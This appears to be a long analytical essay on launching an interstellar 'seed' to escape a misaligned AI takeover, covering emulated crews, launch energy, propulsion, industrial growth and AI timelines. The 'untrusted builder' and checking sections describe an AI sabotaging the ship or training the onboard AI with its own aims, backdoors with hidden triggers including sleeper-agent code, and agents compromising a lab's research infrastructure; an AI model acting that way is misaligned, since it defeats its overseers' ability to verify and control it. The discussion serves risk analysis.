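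One obstacle is scale. Zanichelli and colleagues report that reconstructing the wiring cost about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace. The wiring alone is also not enough, because researchers cannot yet infer from it how each neuron behaves. No method has recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with 302 of them. AI already does much of the tracing and might bring these dates forward, but then people would probably have the dangerous AI before they had the emulations.

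An emulated crew would add little mass to the ship as stored data, but running it could take a lot of computing hardware. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in one brain would fill 100 terabytes, which would fit on memory cards weighing less than 100 grams. But the Allen Institute expects that running a single human brain would take roughly an entire data centre. Özkural had expected a hundred simulated people to run on 20 watts by 2040.

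One good reason to trust an emulation is that its makers could choose to copy someone who had raised children well and handled power decently for decades. No newly trained AI has such a record. But the record would only count if the copy were faithful, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy needs. Most current models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond and affect mood. A copy might therefore have the person's memories but a different temperament. Conversation would be a poor test of whether the copy was faithful, since a good simulation could talk like the original without being a faithful copy.

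Even a perfect copy would be in a position the original had never faced. It might live for centuries, perhaps among duplicates of itself, with complete power over children who could not leave. People who govern well on Earth do so partly because others can refuse, vote or resign. A crew copied from several different people would provide some of these checks, but each extra mind would need its own computing power.

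### Sending only information

The lightest seed would be information with no mass. *AI Safety without Alignment*, a forum post, suggests as a last resort that people "send human biological information" towards the cosmic event horizon, the farthest that anything leaving Earth can ever get. The post says humanity could never reach the information again either. One reader was "moderately sold" on a variation in which people would transmit detailed information about humanity and hope that someone picked it up.

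Transmitting a genome would be easy. It contains about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so a link carrying a million bits a second could send one in under two hours. Nothing that left later could overtake the signal, but somebody would have to receive it to rebuild humanity, and the AI could reach nearly all the same receivers. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than about 16 or 17 billion light-years away. For light that leaves a year later, that limit is only about one light-year closer. The AI's probes would be slower than light and could not get quite so far, but receivers would still have to be billions of light-years away to be safe from them.

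A finder would also have to do the onboard AI's work. It would need to make a living cell from the data, gestate a child and raise it, without having met a human. Barlow regards the odds that other civilisations exist as utterly unknown, and they may never have arisen in this galaxy. If one does exist, Hein and Baxter think it could well be an advanced AI, with values unlikely to match human ones. People who sent their genomes into space to escape a misaligned AI might therefore be leaving their descendants to another AI, which nobody on Earth had tested.

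An archive on the Moon or in deep space would have the same weakness, and the AI that had taken over Earth would be the most likely to find it.

Hein and Baxter describe a less extreme version, in which a machine already at the destination receives DNA data by radio and prints it, perhaps into stem cells it brought along. This would avoid exposing the genetic material to centuries of cosmic rays. But the machine would still have to build the habitat and raise the children, so it would need as much AI as any other seed.

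### Which designs escape the paradox?

Only a ship with adults on board would really escape the paradox of relying on one AI to flee another, because adults could raise the children themselves and check both the machines and one another. The most promising design is probably a few couples with frozen embryos, narrow machines for most of the physical work, and a fixed limit on how far those machines could multiply. Such a ship would lose the small size that made a seed attractive, and would need far more energy and a much bigger construction project within the same launch window. The paradox remains for a ship of a few tonnes, since the other designs either leave the children with a machine or pass them to a copied mind or a stranger whom nobody has been able to test.

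| Design | AI tasks it removes | Main cost | Who would have power over the first children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crew | Raising children and much of the engineering judgement | Thousands of tonnes at least | Human adults |
| Stored plans only | Open-ended design | A much lower chance of success, or decades of scouting | Machines unfit to raise them |
| Limited machines | Unlimited growth, and any task above the cap | A lower chance of success | An AI within its limits |
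| Emulated minds | Planning and raising children | Probably decades of research, and a data centre for each mind | Copies of people |
| Information only | All of them | A tiny or unknown chance of success | Whoever finds the message |

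## Does building the seed also depend on advanced AI?

A ship full of adults is the design that relies least on AI after arrival, but someone still has to build and launch it. The laws of physics don't require the builders to use AI. Engineers designed the Daedalus starship in the 1970s without it, but they assumed the ship's builders would have an industry spread across the solar system. People fleeing an AI takeover would have to create such an industry, or find a way to build the ship without one, in years rather than centuries.

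### How much energy a launch takes

Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit for the payload is 500 tonnes. At a tenth of the speed of light, a payload of that mass would have a kinetic energy of ½ × 500,000 kg × (3 × 10⁷ m/s)², or about 2.3 × 10²⁰ joules. That is more than a third of the world's total energy supply in 2025, which was just over 6 × 10²⁰ joules according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. The table compares this payload with slower and lighter ones.

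| Payload | Share of light speed | Energy of motion (joules) | Equivalent world energy supply | Time to Proxima Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tonnes | 10% | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 4½ months | 42.5 years |
| 500 tonnes | 1% | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 33 hours | 425 years |
| 10 kilograms | 1% | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 2.4 seconds | 425 years |
| 30 grams | 10% | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 0.7 seconds | 42.5 years |

The launch would actually take more energy than this. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a launcher turns half of its energy into motion, which doubles the energy needed. The seed must also carry a rocket to stop. At the exhaust speeds they give, stopping from a tenth of light speed would multiply the launch mass by about 3.3 with a fusion rocket and 12.5 with a fission rocket. Including the launcher's losses and the rocket, launching the 500-tonne seed would take about two and a half years of world energy supply with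 fusion and more than nine with fission.

A laser could push the seed instead, but it would waste more energy. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, gives the final speed of a perfectly reflecting sail as v/c ≈ 2E/mc², where E is the laser energy that reaches it. The energy needed is therefore ½mvc, which is c/v times the kinetic energy, or ten times as much at a tenth of light speed. Most of the rest stays in the reflected light. This hardly matters for the 30-gram payload, since a large power station produces enough energy in a day and a half. A 500-tonne payload would need almost four years of the world's energy supply, and the sail would have no way to stop.

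### What propulsion can do now

Voyager 1 reached one light-day from Earth in November 2026, 49 years after its launch (Gohd, 2026, *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone*). Proxima Centauri is about 1,550 light-days away. Even much nearer targets are difficult to reach. *Propulsion Trades for a 2035-2040 Solar Gravitational Lens Mission* (2026) considers a mission to between 650 and 900 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, at most a three-hundredth of the way to Proxima, and finds that the solar sails such a mission might use are far larger than any that have flown.

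Bailer-Jones considers fusion rockets and laser sails the most promising ways to reach the stars, and both are far beyond present abilities. The Daedalus fusion rocket would have weighed more than 50,000 tonnes at launch, nearly all of it fuel, to send 450 tonnes past Barnard's Star at 12 per cent of light speed without stopping. Its lasers would have ignited 250 fuel pellets a second. At full thrust, the engine would have released energy more than twice as fast as the world now uses it. The best laser-fusion experiments have produced about one ten-thousandth as much energy per pellet, and the leading laboratory fires one or two pellets a day. The fuel also requires helium-3, which is so rare on Earth that the builders might have to mine it on the Moon.

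Breakthrough Starshot was the best-known attempt to build a laser sail. The investor Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 and pledged $100 million for early research. A 100-gigawatt laser would push probes weighing a few grams to 20 per cent of light speed within minutes. In Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, the project's director says it is on hold, and Philip Lubin, the physicist whose plan inspired it, says the $100 million never came. Benford (2026), who led the project's sail team, objects to this account in *Starshot Is a Success Part I*, saying that the project paused in 2024 to reorganise, after spending perhaps $25 million and finding credible solutions to the major problems.

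They disagree mainly about whether to call the project a failure. Benford himself places the results at level 2 on NASA's technology readiness scale, where level 9 means proven in flight. Scientific American cites an estimate that the price of laser power must fall from $100 a watt to between one and five cents. At the present price, a 100-gigawatt laser would cost $10 trillion. Kelvin Long, an engineer who took part, guessed that a launch might be 30 or 40 years away.

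Sail experiments are at a similarly early stage. In *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (2026), Norder, Keşkekler and Norte used a laser to move a tethered sail, two millimetres wide, by 1.75 micrometres. This was about 10,000 times farther than previously measured in a sail of this type. The laser's power density was about 3 per cent of what Starshot would need. Within milliseconds, however, heat was bending the sail more than the light was pushing it. Simulations suggested that a temperature difference of only about 8 °C could make it buckle.

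### Heavy seeds and light seeds

Nobody has the industry needed for a heavy seed or the science needed for a light one. The 500-tonne payload at least consists of recognisable machines, but launching it would take a large share of the world's energy and an engine that exists only as a design. Sending it at 1 per cent of light speed would cut the energy a hundredfold, but the embryos and computers would have to survive for more than four centuries.

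The 30-gram seed would take little energy to launch, but no one knows how to fit a factory and an AI into 30 grams. Armstrong says in his 2018 talk *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe* that many people find the figure ridiculous, though he can't tell whether they think it too high or too low. Stopping the seed would be as hard as getting it to copy itself. To brake from a tenth of light speed, it would need about 70 grams of fusion rocket, including fuel, and today's fusion machines fill buildings. A magnetic sail, which slows a ship by pushing against the thin gas between stars, would save fuel, but Bailer-Jones expects one to weigh tonnes, so only a heavy ship could use it.

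AI is the most likely way to get either the missing industry or the missing science quickly. It could run factories that grow with little human labour, or work out how to build machines a few molecules across.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how an automated industry could supply vast amounts of energy. It would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines would use the power to mine ore, refine it and launch it into orbit around the Sun, where they would turn it into mirrors and generators. These would beam power back to Mercury, so the machines could mine faster.

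The calculation assumes that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet, and that half of Mercury's mass is usable. It also assumes that each batch of material takes five years to process and put in place. On these assumptions, the machines would take the whole planet apart in 31 years, and most of the mass would leave in the last four. Coilguns, which accelerate a projectile with a long row of electromagnets, could then launch the probes.

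One escape seed needs far less energy than Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to send probes to every reachable galaxy. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of their solar collectors would deliver about 3 gigawatts. Gathering enough energy in ten years for a 500-tonne seed with a fusion brake would take about 1,600 square kilometres of collectors, a square 40 kilometres on each side. Building them would use almost none of Mercury's material, but nobody has yet built even one square kilometre of solar collectors in space.

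Armstrong thinks the world could put the first square kilometre of solar collectors on Mercury in perhaps 15 years if everyone wanted to. His main assumption is that the loop can be closed, so that the collectors power the making of more collectors. If it can, growth is exponential and the other details matter little. But closing the loop takes machines that can mine, refine, build and repair with nobody on site, which is most of what a seed has to do on arrival. Builders who took this route would therefore need much of the seed's AI before they could launch the seed. That order didn't matter to Armstrong and Sandberg because their plan had millennia to spare.

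Like Barlow, Sandberg thinks that this AI might not have to be very general. He told Muehlhauser, in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, that many animals build elaborate structures without much general intelligence, and he listed the question for further research. Beaver dams give some support to this view for digging and hauling, but not for refining metals or designing launchers.

### When would sending seeds make sense?

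Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, treats automated space industry as a threshold in a civilisation's history, after which AI systems can design, run, repair and extend industry away from the home planet without constant human supervision, and can launch probes to nearby stars. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed would then cost almost nothing. Ivliev argues that some civilisations would be bound to send such probes as backups. These quiet seeds would be small, slow, dormant for long periods and limited in how much they could copy themselves. Some might carry genomes or embryos.

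Ivliev states the condition for sending them as

pV > c

Here V is the value that a civilisation places on its survival and heritage, p is the probability that a catastrophe would destroy it if it stayed in one place, and c is the cost of the seeds. Since c would be tiny, even a small p could justify the programme. Ivliev uses the argument to explain why people see no sign of aliens. If any old civilisation nearby had passed the threshold, its probes should be here, so probably none did.

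The condition leaves out the chance that a seed works. If s is the probability that the seed succeeds and escapes the catastrophe, the condition becomes psV > c. For an asteroid strike, s depends mainly on engineering. For an AI takeover, it also depends on whether the hostile AI follows the seed and whether the onboard AI is safe, so even a very cheap seed could be a poor investment. Ivliev also gives no design to support his 10-kilogram figure. He keeps the requirements low by allowing for spare parts and only partial self-replication. That might be enough for an archive, but not for a settlement that must eventually make everything it uses.

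Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from the threshold. He cites SpaceX's plans for as many as a million data-centre satellites as a sign that companies are pursuing some of the components, though he notes that the engineering is unproven. He also lists AI alignment among the hard problems that may stop civilisations before the threshold. On his account, a civilisation able to send quiet seeds has already survived the arrival of advanced AI, whereas an escape seed would have to leave before anyone knew whether humanity would survive it.

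### The untrusted builder

If AI builds the seed, the danger starts before launch. The AI that designs the ship might be the one people are fleeing, or another with the same faults. If it were misaligned but had not yet shown it, it could sabotage the seed, for example by specifying a seal that would fail thirty years into a 42-year voyage. It might do this to keep people within its control. Or it could use the seed for its own ends. People would be paying for a starship with a self-replicating factory on board, and if the AI that designed the ship also trained the onboard AI, it could give that AI its own aims. The seed might then work perfectly and found a colony for the misaligned AI.

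People might check the plans and miss a hidden fault. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how to hide a fault in a compiler, the program that translates human-readable code into machine instructions. The altered compiler adds a secret way in whenever it translates a login program. It also adds the alteration to each new version of itself, so the fault survives even after someone removes it from the readable code. A factory that makes its own machine tools could pass on a hidden fault in much the same way.

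### Can people check the work?

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 and 97 do. If starship designs were also much easier to check than to produce, people could let an untrusted AI design a ship and keep only the parts that passed inspection.

Mathematical proof is the best case. In the proof checker Lean, a small, trusted program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*). The same method can verify software. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), reports in a presentation also called *Lean* that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the result correct. Lean's kernel had a fault in 2026, but Lean (2026) lists several independently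 written kernels, and a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug.

It is harder to make sure that the theorem is the one people wanted. The requirement for zlib was that decompressing compressed data should return the original. AI Engineer (2026) points out that the theorem covers only inputs smaller than one gibibyte, a condition the plain-language requirement leaves out. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) makes a similar point about the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 of them came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). OpenAI had not said that the code in those papers did so. On a seed, a proof that an airlock is safe might likewise hold only within a range of pressures that people overlook.

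In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes that people write the specification and AI write the program and a proof that the program meets it. He also conjectures that as neural networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract more of the networks' knowledge into ordinary code with proofs of safety. This might work well for a furnace or an air supply, but not for parenting. AI also produces software faster than people verify it. De Moura (2026) notes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and that nobody was formally verifying it.

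Hardware is much harder to check. A proof about a chip's design does not cover the chip that comes out of the factory. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan showed that a manufacturer could add a malicious circuit as small as a single logic gate, which stays inactive until a rare sequence of operations triggers it. Inspectors can cut chips open and compare them with the plans, but this destroys the chips, so the seed would have to fly with uninspected ones.

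Sabotage may be hardest to detect in trained networks. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that whoever trains a network can plant a back door that no practical test of its answers will find, as long as certain standard cryptography is secure. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A hostile builder could choose a trigger that occurs only at the destination, such as the birth of the first child.

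The makers could therefore use untrusted AI mainly for parts that people can test before launch, such as power stations, launchers and radiation shields, and train the onboard AI themselves by methods they understand. This favours a heavy seed made of familiar machines, because a 30-gram seed would depend on science that perhaps only the AI would understand. But a heavy seed takes far more industry to launch, and the makers would have to finish the building and checking within the launch window.

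## Is there enough time to build and launch a seed before control is lost?

The launch window opens when AI able to build a seed arrives, and closes when people lose control. Counting from its opening, suppose that research takes R years, construction takes C years and the window lasts W years. The makers can launch only if

R + C < W

because an AI that controlled Earth could stop them. If the AI then sends something after the seed, launching in time is not enough. Let H be the head start that the seed needs, and D the delay between the takeover and the pursuer's departure. The seed arrives first only if

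R + C + H < W + D

The makers can reduce R and C by starting early on the parts that don't need advanced AI. They can reduce H only by choosing a nearer star or a faster seed.

### How much of a head start?

For a destination d light-years away, with speeds as fractions of the speed of light, the head start in years is

H = d × (1/seed speed − 1/pursuer speed)

If we ignore the time each ship spends speeding up and slowing down, a seed travelling at a tenth of light speed takes 42.5 years to reach a star 4.25 light-years away, roughly the distance of Proxima Centauri. A pursuer at half light speed takes 8.5 years, so the seed must leave more than 34 years earlier to arrive first.

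| Distance (light-years) | Seed speed | Pursuer speed | Head start (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 1% | 50% | 416.5 |
| 4.25 | 10% | 20% | 21 |
| 4.25 | 10% | 50% | 34 |
| 4.25 | 10% | 99% | 38 |
| 4.25 | 20% | 50% | 13 |
| 50 | 10% | 50% | 400 |

The head start the seed needs grows in proportion to the star's distance, so choosing a more distant star makes the problem worse. The pursuer's speed matters less than the seed's. Even a pursuer travelling at almost the speed of light would add only about four years to the 34-year head start.

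These figures also understate what the colonists need, since a seed that arrived a week before its pursuer would gain nothing. For the first children to be adults when the pursuer arrives, the makers must add at least twenty years, plus the time the machines take to build a habitat.

### Garrett's race between AI and space settlement

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that civilisations usually run out of time. He proposes AI as a "Great Filter", an obstacle that stops almost every civilisation from spreading, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations.

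He reasons that AI can improve with few physical constraints because it is mainly a problem of computing and information. Space travel is limited by energy and materials, and by unsolved problems in medicine and government. He thinks AI might surpass humans within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or possibly centuries. In the meantime, rival groups might give AI control of weapons and accidentally start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might decide that living things use too many resources and release a lethal virus. A civilisation with several planets could lose one and learn from the disaster, but he expects advanced AI to arrive before humans have settled other planets.

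Garrett concludes that a civilisation able to communicate by radio lasts only 100 to 200 years. He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which estimates how many such civilisations exist in the galaxy at once:

N = R\* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The first three terms are the rate at which stars form, the fraction with planets, and the number of suitable planets around each. They multiply to about 0.1. The next three are the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and technology. On an optimistic view these also multiply to 0.1, so N is about 0.01 × L, or one to two civilisations, which is too few for astronomers to expect to find any.

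The silence is weak evidence for this because Garrett assumes a value for L rather than deriving it. He notes that biologists favour much lower values for the three life terms. If the product of those terms were one millionth, the galaxy would contain only 0.1 civilisations on average, even if each lasted a million years.

Garrett's account also has trouble if the AI outlives its makers. He says a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to exploring space and might spread across the galaxy. If superintelligences regularly killed their makers and survived, astronomers should be more likely to see signs of them. His account therefore requires the machines to perish too, which a nuclear war might explain but a lethal virus would not. He also treats the distance between planets as real protection against AI, whereas Ord expects a misaligned AI to threaten every planet at once.

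A seed's makers need to know only whether AI will mature before starflight, so they can ignore most of this. Garrett's comparison of the two is plausible even if we set aside what he says about aliens. But he adds that AI will probably be a key tool for settling other planets, so space technology could speed up sharply once AI matures. The makers' chances would then depend on how long people have such AI before they lose control of it.

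### How fast is AI moving?

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence within a year. The group has since revised its expectations in both directions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the step to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

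Less than two months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the other way in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would value above all its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, unless somebody deliberately slows things down, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

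The November change rests on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. But outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative, to avoid helping competitors, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they had. Anyone planning a seed from outside the leading companies would have to guess how much time was left.

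OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 days for every day worked by a human researcher. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

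Two months later, OpenAI released new estimates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

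The most dramatic figure concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's record of how badly 13 of its models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

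gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a duller explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from about March 2026 combined two years of research at once. The curve would then show a company catching up, and should flatten again. This fits the timing well, though a catch-up doesn't rule out some real acceleration as well.

The makers cannot tell from any of these measures when the window will open or close. An AI that can do AI research may not be able to design a starship, and people might keep control of a superintelligence for some time, or lose control to something weaker. But if the AI Futures Project is roughly right about the pace, AI will go from automating programming to superintelligence in one or two years. Others are much less sure when this will begin. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, says no one knows whether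 AI able to do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

### How fast can industry grow?

Factories take longer to copy than software. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, predicts that physical growth will start later than AI growth and be slower at first. Developers have plenty of data about office work but little about manual work. They can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as they have trained it, but would need years to build millions of robots.

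Forethought divides the growth in physical output into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might raise output about tenfold through better workers, better-run firms and people moving out of office jobs. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines copy themselves as living things do. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought puts the fastest plausible doubling time at days or weeks.

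The first robot factories would take an estimated one year or so to reproduce themselves. American manufacturers own physical capital worth roughly twice the value they add each year, so the sector could produce its own replacement in about two years. Good AI management might cut this to between six months and a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Binder reaches a similar figure more carefully. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it owns. He then uses von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. As a simple example, if machines worth $100 make $80 of new machines a year, and $10 of these replace worn-out ones, the stock grows by 70 per cent a year and doubles in about 16 months. An ordinary economy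 can't grow this fast because it would have nobody to operate the extra machines. Binder finds that once robots can operate them, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

The start would be slower. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, because the robots and the tools to make them hardly exist yet. Electricity supply would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

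*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, covers that start in detail. In 2025 manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots, and annual output had been doubling every six months from almost nothing. They also made 570,000 robotic arms, and that output had been doubling about every eight years. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Existing suppliers of precision gears could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

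If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that human managers run the expansion and leave out robots that build robots, so a capable AI might beat these figures. But in one of their comparisons, from the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from near zero, even with almost unlimited government money.

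### Adding up the years

Growing an industrial base a thousandfold takes ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. How long that takes depends on whether growth speeds up. Forethought estimates that the number of robots will grow twice as fast after every one to five doublings, as manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply.

| Pattern of growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 20 months | Almost 17 years |
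| Doubling every year | 10 years |
| Every year at first, with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| Every year at first, with the growth rate doubling after every doubling | 2 years |
| Doubling every month | 10 months |

Launching a heavy seed could take an even larger expansion, of about 16,000-fold. Armstrong thought the world might build a first square kilometre of solar collectors on Mercury in 15 years. Expanding that to 16,000 square kilometres, enough to gather the launch energy for a 500-tonne seed in about a year, would take 14 doublings. Building the collectors and gathering the energy would take 30 years if the area doubled every year, and still about 17 if it doubled every month, because the first square kilometre alone takes 15.

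The spacecraft itself also takes time. Real deep-space missions, which carry no factory and need no new kind of engine, have taken between four and eleven years from approval to launch:

| Mission | Approved | Launched |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | 1972 | 1977 |
| New Horizons (to Pluto) | 2001 | 2006 |
| Juice (to Jupiter's moons) | 2012 | 2023 |
| Europa Clipper | 2015 | 2024 |

Some of those years were spent waiting for money and approval, which frightened governments could provide faster. AI could also do much of the design work in weeks. But it can't speed up a pregnancy, so each full trial of an artificial womb would take nearly nine months, and the makers would want many trials, each fixing faults found in the last. If they insisted on watching even one machine-raised child grow up, the research alone would take about twenty years. A ship carrying adults could skip both tests.

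Suppose research overlaps with construction and the makers launch the seed 30 years after the window opens. The seed needs a 34-year head start, so the pursuer must not leave before year 64. If industry grew fast enough for them to launch after two years, the pursuer still must not leave before year 36, because faster growth removes most of the construction time but doesn't shorten the head start the seed needs.

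### Fast growth helps the pursuer too

The AI that took over Earth would inherit its factories and any launcher the seed's makers had left behind, and could keep expanding them while the seed coasted with the same few tonnes of equipment. The AI could spend up to 34 years building a pursuer that travels at half light speed and still catch a seed travelling at a tenth of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that taking the whole of Mercury apart would take 31 years, so the AI could do that first and still have three years left.

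Binder points out that when production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times the production of its rival. The makers of a seed could face the same disadvantage, because an AI with robots loyal to it could outbuild people who were still assembling their own. Slow growth would hold back both sides. If industry doubled only every six years, the AI's would grow about fiftyfold in 34 years, which might not be enough to build a starship. But at that rate the makers would have had little chance of launching one before they lost control.

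Fast growth does help in one way, by letting the makers build a faster seed. A seed at half light speed would need no head start against a pursuer at the same speed, and under four years against one at 90 per cent of light speed. But the fuel needed for braking rises so steeply with speed that a seed with the fusion brake Armstrong and Sandberg describe would take about 6,500 times as much energy to launch at half light speed as at a tenth. Supplying that energy would take just under 13 extra doublings, or about 13 years at one doubling a year. The faster seed would need a head start more than 30 years shorter, but the makers would have to wait those 13 years on Earth, before the takeover.

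Faster industrial growth could also let an AI overthrow humanity sooner, Forethought notes, because many routes to takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations and chip factories would have a reason to wait, so the window might last for the several years that automation takes. But robots would become able to build a starship without people at about the same time as the AI stopped needing people at all.

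### What could widen the window?

A slower takeoff would help if it lengthened the time between the AI that can build a seed and the AI that can take over. Delaying both by the same amount would leave that time unchanged. When Lifland and Kokotajlo slowed the *AI 2027* scenario to 65 per cent of its speed, the transition to superintelligence took about a year and a half instead of one year. For the transition to last the 30 years of the Mercury example, AI would have to progress at about 3 per cent of the scenario's original speed.

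A pause would help more, but only if it began once AI could help build a seed and kept AI from becoming able to take over. An earlier pause would be welcome for other reasons, but the builders would still lack the AI they need.

A recent delay at Anthropic gives some idea of how much time a company can gain by holding back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

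Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The company's other research continues while the training run waits. A thousandfold expansion takes ten years at yearly doubling, and gaining that much time would require about 1,200 to 1,800 such delays.

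Waiting periods would gain more time. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day trial period, if it stayed in force throughout the takeoff, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These delays would help with checking a model's safety, but building and launching a seed takes years.

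Restrictions on one activity also tend to shift work to others. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted a model called Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models.

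Longer pauses would need agreement between companies and probably between countries. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Pachocki later suggested that companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Companies could therefore keep improving their models under a limit on loss alone.

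Amodei thinks stopping AI development completely is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international slowdown lasting many years. Only a slowdown about as long as Lifland's would realistically give a seed's makers enough time to build and launch it.

People could instead launch with simple technology, without waiting for advanced AI. They could probably send a small payload out of the solar system within ten years, but at Voyager 1's speed it would take 75,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri. An AI could take over at any time in the next 70,000 years and still get there first. Without advanced AI on board, the payload would also have nothing to rebuild industry or raise children.

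In 2006 Andrew Kennedy calculated when interstellar travellers should wait for a faster ship instead of leaving at once. If ships could reach 1 per cent of light speed today and their speed doubled every 20 years, a traveller who left now would take 425 years to reach Proxima Centauri, while one who waited 60 years would get there in 113 years, including the wait. People fleeing a misaligned AI may not have 60 years to wait, and if they leave early, the AI might overtake them in a faster ship.

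If the AI does not pursue the ship, the makers don't need a head start and only have to launch before the takeover. But even an AI indifferent to people might pursue the colonists, in case they one day built a superintelligence of their own. The makers could try to hide the destination, although an AI with access to Earth's records might find it. If it didn't, it could send probes to all the nearby stars.

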